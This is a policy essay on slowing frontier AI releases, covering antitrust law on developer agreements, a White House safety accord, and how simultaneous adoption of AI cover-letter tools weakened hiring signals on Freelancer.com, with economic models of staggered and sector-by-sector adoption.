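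Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so in the table's terms, Anthropic had chosen to wait while a rival released.

The comparison is inexact because Anthropic kept selling new models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). It had also just raised 81.3 billion dollars in the largest stock market launch in history, so it could afford a delay more easily than most companies. Still, Anthropic accepted a cost that its February policy would have allowed it to avoid.

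UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Other critics wanted a complete ban, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

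### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two bakeries can each decide to bake less bread, but they can't agree with each other to do so, because their customers would probably get less bread and pay more for it. AI developers compete partly by improving their models quickly, so an agreement to improve them more slowly could count as an illegal limit on what customers receive.

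Such an agreement may break antitrust law even if its intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

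On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July letter as evidence of earlier coordination, because its signatories had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

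The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and the public evidence for one is weak. Altman promised to let evaluators in, which would not necessarily make ChatGPT worse, and Musk expected research to continue at the same speed. OpenAI and Google both released new frontier models within about two months. Subscribers would also struggle to show what better model they would otherwise have received. But a company that loses a private competition case usually pays three times the damage, so its lawyers may advise it to avoid even conversations that a court would probably allow.

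The plaintiffs do not object when a company slows down on its own. They also accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. In a separate case, other plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, some of which are also defendants in the antitrust case, to stop them developing AI at all.

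### The waiver and the White House accord

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. In his September essay, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Both can be right, because sharing a method for testing models carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on when to release them.

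The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September can be read as the waiver, because the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute companies for attending meetings that the president had endorsed in writing. The signatories agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

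The accord has less legal weight than this reading implies, because a president's signature on a voluntary document does not change the Sherman Act or stop customers from suing. The clause covers safety standards, and none of the reported terms limits how fast companies may improve their models. The accord therefore gives some political protection to the conversations that Altman thought companies could already have, but much less to the limits in Amodei's second step.

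Congress could exempt an agreement to slow down from competition law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow certain voluntary agreements made for national defence. Officials have to supervise the process, and the attorney general must find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify, and an administration that opposes a slowdown is unlikely to use the law this way.

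### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry should not police itself and that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both wait two months, Anthropic is still three months ahead. A joint delay can therefore protect the leader's position even if its chief executive sincerely fears the technology.

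Safety rules can also keep out smaller companies. If evaluators and audits cost 20 million dollars a year, a developer with 40 billion dollars in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while one with 50 million dollars would spend 40 per cent. The newsletter AI Central argues that the accord's signatories wrote rules they already followed and would benefit if these became law. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has called the laboratories' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. His agency enforces competition law, so his view makes it riskier for the companies to rely on the accord as a waiver.

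The effect on competition depends on which companies have to wait. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so if every developer followed it, a company that was catching up could keep working while the leader waited. That would reduce the leader's advantage, whereas an equal delay for everyone would preserve it. A private agreement would let the companies that stand to benefit choose which kind of delay to adopt.

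Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, has a different objection to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. The order against Claude Fable 5 makes this a reasonable worry. It supports giving developers hearings and appeals under any such law, but gives little support to letting the companies set the pace themselves.

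### Will buyers reward developers that accept checks?

Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers can change developers' incentives without a treaty. A hospital has to answer to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so both adopt AI slowly if they cannot defend what it does. A developer can make adoption easier to defend by showing who checked a model, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such a developer will sell more, and that its rivals will have to offer the same.

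If such customers added more than 1 point to the value of waiting in the two-developer table, each developer would do better by waiting, whatever its rival did. A smaller reward would leave both with a reason to release early.

There is some evidence that the mechanism works. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Oregon, a large buyer, has also acted. In September its governor ordered safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews.

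None of this shows that customers will pay more for a model that outsiders have checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues give no sales data, and three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions. Amodei also has an interest in presenting Anthropic's caution as influential. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

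Buyers also care most about risks to themselves. A bank may pay for evidence that a model reads loan applications correctly, but it has less reason to pay for proof that criminals cannot use the same model against a hospital. Buyers also might not reward a developer for slowing down, because a company could pass every check and still release models as fast as before.

The checks may also turn out weaker than the developers promised. Zvi complains that OpenAI and Anthropic both give their evaluators limited access, and thinks they do so partly to protect their intellectual property. A hospital that sees only the evaluator's name on a report would have trouble noticing that a check was weaker than promised.

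Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the reward is "not automatic". If buyers do not ask who checked a model, the first developer to pay for the checks gains nothing. They therefore suggest that developers start by publishing who can stop a model and how long each model takes to build and check, which they could do without slowing down. To create a binding power to stop training, they propose a contract that takes effect only once enough laboratories have signed, so that no company has to go first. Because the contract would be an agreement between competitors, the companies that signed it might need the legal protection that Amodei requested.

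## Job applications: what happens when everyone adopts a model at once

The developers who talked about slowing down in 2026 mainly wanted time to make their models safer. Everyone else may need time too, because a new model can disrupt arrangements that worked only while a task took effort. The risk is greatest with simultaneous adoption, when most of a model's users start using it at nearly the same time.

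Job applications are an unusually well-measured case of many people adopting a model at once. A cover letter tailored to the job used to help employers judge applicants, partly because it took effort to write. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that takes effort can signal ability if able people find it easier than others do. Once a chatbot can write the letter for anyone, the letter no longer takes effort, so it may stop signaling ability.

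### Before and after ChatGPT on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the internal records of Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for those jobs. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button.

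The researchers had a language model score about 1.6 million proposals on nine questions. Five asked whether the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, for example by showing an understanding of its goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time a worker took from opening the job post to applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

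In that earlier period, a score one standard deviation higher helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because the same worker's proposals were usually more tailored when they took longer to write, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15. Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. A high score also no longer predicted a good result. Scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could learn much less about the worker from the difference.

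### Who gets the job when letters are worthless

These records do not directly measure each worker's ability. AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how fast freelancers worked. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They used workers' prices and effort to estimate each worker's ability and cost of doing a job, then simulated the same market without any written signals.

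In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These are relative changes, so an able worker with a 5 per cent chance of getting a job would have about a 4 per cent chance instead. Without letters, workers had to compete more on price, and able workers tended to have higher costs. Able workers with the highest costs fared worst and were hired 24 per cent less often.

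Employers hired weaker workers but paid about 5 per cent less, and were slightly better off overall. Workers as a group lost 4 per cent of their gains from the market, even though writing applications no longer took any effort.

The evidence that cover letters lost their value as a signal is stronger than the evidence that hiring changed as a result. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also used Freelancer data, found that cover letters had become less informative but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The matching result is compatible with the simulation, in which employers filled nearly as many jobs but with different people, though the wage result fits less well.

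The raw figures are also inconclusive. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, though other things changed over those years. But the lowest bidder won 24 per cent of filled jobs before ChatGPT and only 16 per cent afterwards, which is odd if employers had come to rely more on price. This may be partly because each job attracted more than twice as many applications, so any one bidder was less likely to win.

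### One early user and a hundred users

A hypothetical market shows why people adopt a tool that leaves most of them worse off. Suppose 100 freelancers, 60 able and 40 less able, compete for 30 jobs. Getting a job is worth $100 to any of them, after the cost of doing the work. Writing a tailored letter takes $10 worth of an able worker's time and $60 worth of a less able worker's.

At first, employers hire only people who send tailored letters. Each of the 60 able workers has a 50 per cent chance of a job. That chance is worth $50 and a letter costs them $10 to write, so each gains $40. A less able worker who also sent a letter would have a 49 per cent chance, worth $49, but the letter would cost $60, so less able workers don't send one. Nobody gains by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium.

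Suppose one of the less able workers gets an AI model that writes the letter for free. That worker's expected gain rises from nothing to $49. If an able worker gets it first instead, that worker saves $10, which raises the gain from $40 to $50. Either way, the first user is better off using it.

When all 100 use the model, everyone sends a tailored letter and employers can only pick at random. Each worker has a 30 per cent chance of being hired, which is worth $30. The 60 able workers are $10 worse off than before the model existed. None of them can fix this by going back to writing by hand, because employers would not know who had written their own letter and the worker would spend $10 for nothing.

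Employers now hire 12 less-able workers on average. If an able worker is worth $200 more to an employer than a less-able one, employers lose $2,400 in total, four times the $600 worth of time that the able workers save.

A new equilibrium is possible if employers replace the letter with a supervised test that applicants take without AI. Suppose the test takes $15 worth of an able worker's time and $60 worth of a less able worker's, and costs employers $10 per person to run. Able workers take the test, and less able workers don't, for the same reason as before.

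| | Letters by hand | Everyone uses AI | Supervised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Able worker's expected gain** | $40 | $30 | $35 |
| **Less able worker's expected gain** | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| **Able workers among the 30 hired** | 30 | 18 on average | 30 |
| **Employers' total loss compared with letters by hand** | – | $2,400 | $600 |

The example treats poor letters as a sign of poor work, which is unfair to a good programmer who writes badly in English. AI could help that person, but employers on Freelancer.com had paid for tailoring and not, as far as Galdin and Silbert could tell, for general polish. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters and did not bring more interviews.

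### Why a new equilibrium is hard to reach

The supervised test works in the example because all the employers accept it. If each employer ran its own test, an applicant for ten jobs would spend $150 worth of time for a prize of $100. But applicants won't take a shared test until employers recognise it, and employers have little reason to recognise a test that few applicants have taken.

Testing everyone separately would be expensive for employers too. A firm sometimes has to choose among 250 or more candidates, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin said employers on Freelancer.com receive about 60 applications within a few minutes.

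Employers on the website seem to have turned to workers' reputations there. Before ChatGPT, a noticeably better reputation score was worth as much to a worker as a $28 lower price. By 2024 it was worth as much as a $46 lower price. Relying on reputation is sensible for each employer, but it is a poor replacement for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and workers' other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. It also hurts newcomers, who have no record on the website and whose share of applications had risen from 13 to 21 per cent.

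Employers could instead reward letters that people wrote themselves. *Labor market signals* found that recruiters valued good human-written letters more once they learned that applicants were using language models. To act on that preference, recruiters would need to know which letters were human-written, but Freelancer.com does not show employers which workers used its tool.

Each institution's solution also depends on what the others do. An employer that stops trusting cover letters may ask for references, but referees can use a chatbot too. It may rely on university grades instead, while universities are rewriting their exams because students use the same models. If universities move to oral exams, whose results are harder to compare, employers may have to change their methods again.

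The next model may arrive before employers have adjusted to the last one. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of models' abilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on the index, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. If employers needed six months to design and agree on a test for applicants, three or four new leaders could appear in the meantime, and one of them might be able to pass the test. GPT-4, by contrast, led for 352 days, so schools and employers had almost a year before a better model replaced it.

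Institutions have to start again less often than every seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and many people do not switch to each new leader. A slightly better chatbot would not have improved cover letters much in 2024, because the older ones already wrote them well enough. The seven-week figure is a better guide to how often a school or employer needs to check whether its methods still work.

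### When employers share one algorithm

Employers with too many applications can use AI to rank them. An individual firm may hire better candidates this way, but Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms sharing an algorithm can hire worse candidates overall than if each relied on its own staff, even if the algorithm is more accurate.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use a ranking by its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical.

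The proof assumes that a more accurate ranking gives a better first choice on average. It also needs two conditions:

- **First choices are worth having.** When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list.
- **Weaker competition helps.** The firm that chooses second does better if the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

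Under these conditions, however good the firms' staff are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people if both relied on their staff. Not every better algorithm has this effect, since a nearly perfect one would improve hiring for both firms.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Staff rank the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent. The table uses the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking mistakes. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability, here by 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm.

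| Rankings used | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both firms use staff** | 71.4 | 52.7 | 124.1 |
| **One uses staff, one the algorithm** | 72.5 | 52.8 | 125.3 |
| **Both use the algorithm** | 73.6 | 50.0 | 123.6 |

The algorithm improves the first firm's hire, but the second firm then gets the next name on the same list. If the algorithm has underrated an excellent candidate, both firms may miss that person. If the second firm's staff assessed the candidates independently, they would sometimes correct the mistake.

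This will not stop either firm from adopting the algorithm. When both use staff, each can expect a hire worth 62.1. If one firm switches to the algorithm, it can expect 63.8 and its rival 61.4. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both with 61.8, slightly less than when both used staff.

The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in its model of a hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models. A small average loss can also hide serious harm to one person, since an applicant whom a shared algorithm underrates may be turned down everywhere.

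Real employers use different AI products and give them different instructions, so their lists will not be identical, but the lists will be more alike if most firms switch to the same leading model. In the example, the two firms together do best when only one of them uses the algorithm, which is a reason to avoid having every firm switch.

### Why gradual adoption can be best

Employers can usually return to earlier hiring methods, if slowly, but some uses of a new technology are harder to reverse. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. They give the example of AI in secondary schools, which schools may be unable to remove even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

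Their model has many sectors, such as education or finance, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the harm appears at an unpredictable time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The harm is larger when the technology is more powerful. Each year without harm makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe.

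A sector should switch only if this simplified condition holds:

*gain this year > chance that the harm appears this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck*

Suppose the new technology would be worth $10 million a year each to schools and to hospitals. It has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a 20 per cent chance each year that the harm appears. The chance of harm in the first year is therefore 8 per cent. A sector that has switched has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck, which would cost schools $200 million and hospitals $1 billion.

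The expected loss in the first year is $8 million for schools and $40 million for hospitals, so schools should switch now and hospitals should wait. If nothing goes wrong for nine years, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 40 to about 8 per cent. The expected loss for hospitals is then about $8 million a year, less than the $10 million gain, so they can switch too. Hospitals lose some gains by waiting, but they avoid a mistake they might be unable to undo.

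Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In their model, a more powerful technology does more damage if it proves harmful. When future gains are growing quickly, a short delay also gives up little compared with the gains still to come. This result holds only if the harm would exceed the benefit, and over short periods the appeal of a better technology can outweigh the reasons for delay.

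In the economic model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm they cause. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If governments cannot set taxes by sector, they can still improve outcomes by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

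The assumption that fits AI least well is that people learn about a technology's dangers at the same speed however many sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by noting that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which testers can study in a laboratory, but wrong for cover letters, because a single user sees only that the tool works. If harms that appear only with widespread use matter most, a society that doesn't use the technology anywhere learns little by waiting.

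### Is adoption really so fast?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse the release of a model with its effect on the economy. A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, but organisations need years to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. On this view, society will have time to adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies.

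The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years for half of all firms to use it. Many of the firms that already use AI may use it only for small tasks.

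But a survey of firms does not count job applicants, who can start using a chatbot without asking a manager or redesigning a building. People competing for a job also have a stronger reason to adopt quickly, because they lose if their rivals do so first. Hospitals may adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while the people applying to work there start using it within a few months.

A signal can also fail long before everyone uses AI. Workers used the website's own tool for only 14 per cent of the applications after ChatGPT's release, though others surely used chatbots elsewhere. In the market of 100 freelancers, if 20 of the 40 less able workers used AI, a quarter of the tailored letters would come from less able workers. Employers would then trust all tailored letters less, including the ones written without AI.

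Slow adoption by institutions can even make the problem worse. If applicants change within months but employers take years, employers will keep using a method that no longer works until they catch up. This gap matters more here than the average speed of adoption across the economy.

### Release by user, by market or by date

Developers often release a model to a few users first. This can reveal faults that show up in individual conversations, and restricting a model for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. But a trial with 1 per cent of job applicants would have been misleading. Those applicants would have had better letters and more offers, and the developer would have concluded that the tool helped people find work.

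Releasing a tool to some people in a market also gives them an advantage over the rest. The first less able user in the example gained $49, part of which came from everyone who had written a letter by hand. If the early users are those who can pay, as with the website's tool, the advantage goes to people with money.

Releasing the tool to one whole market at a time would avoid both problems. Freelancer.com could have offered it for design jobs first and for coding jobs six months later. Everyone applying for the same work would have had the same tool, and the company could have compared the two markets to see whether employers still found good workers. Employers would also have had time to try a replacement for the letter before the tool reached everyone.

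This approach works better for a product than for a general-purpose model. Even if the website had kept its tool out of coding jobs, applicants could have asked ChatGPT for a cover letter. A rule that kept AI out of hospitals would be easier to enforce, because hospitals buy software through official channels and answer to regulators. If a model's weights are open, there may be no single company that could stagger its release.

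Developers could instead release new frontier models only on fixed dates, such as in January and July, so that schools could plan a whole term around what the current models can do. Each release would probably be a bigger improvement, though, and everyone would get it at once. Fixed dates would help most if developers described a model's new abilities several weeks beforehand, so that a university could change an exam before its students had the model.

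Delay also has drawbacks. A person who could have used the model to find work in January has to wait until July, and a patient may lose much more. Staggering is therefore most justified when a harm would be hard to reverse and someone will use the delay to measure the effects or prepare a replacement.

### Who could order a staggered release

A developer can stagger its own releases, but it would lose customers to any rival that did not. An agreement among developers on common release dates would face the same competition law as an agreement to slow down. A government would therefore have to set any binding schedule.

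The US government has no clear power to limit a model's release to protect the job market. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model to particular users or functions, but only when it could cause many deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A failing job market is not that kind of danger. Officials persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to selected customers first, but they were worried about cyberattacks, and they relied on OpenAI's agreement.

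The European Commission has more power to act, because it can restrict a model that poses a serious systemic risk, and the EU's AI Act counts harm to society as a whole among such risks. But it would struggle to show that weaker cover letters were serious enough. China's regulator could in principle delay some services, since many require a filing before the public can use them, but its national standard covers a service's output, not its effect on a market.

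Sector regulators have the most useful powers. A health regulator can limit AI in hospitals and an education ministry can limit it in schools, whatever models are on sale. This is close to the sector-by-sector policy Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, and it doesn't require control over the developer. It also lets a regulator that knows the sector decide when the evidence is good enough.

No single regulator oversees job applications, and no official can watch what applicants type at home. A labour ministry could still help with the part employers find hardest to do alone, by paying for a supervised test that many of them accept and updating it when a new model can pass it.
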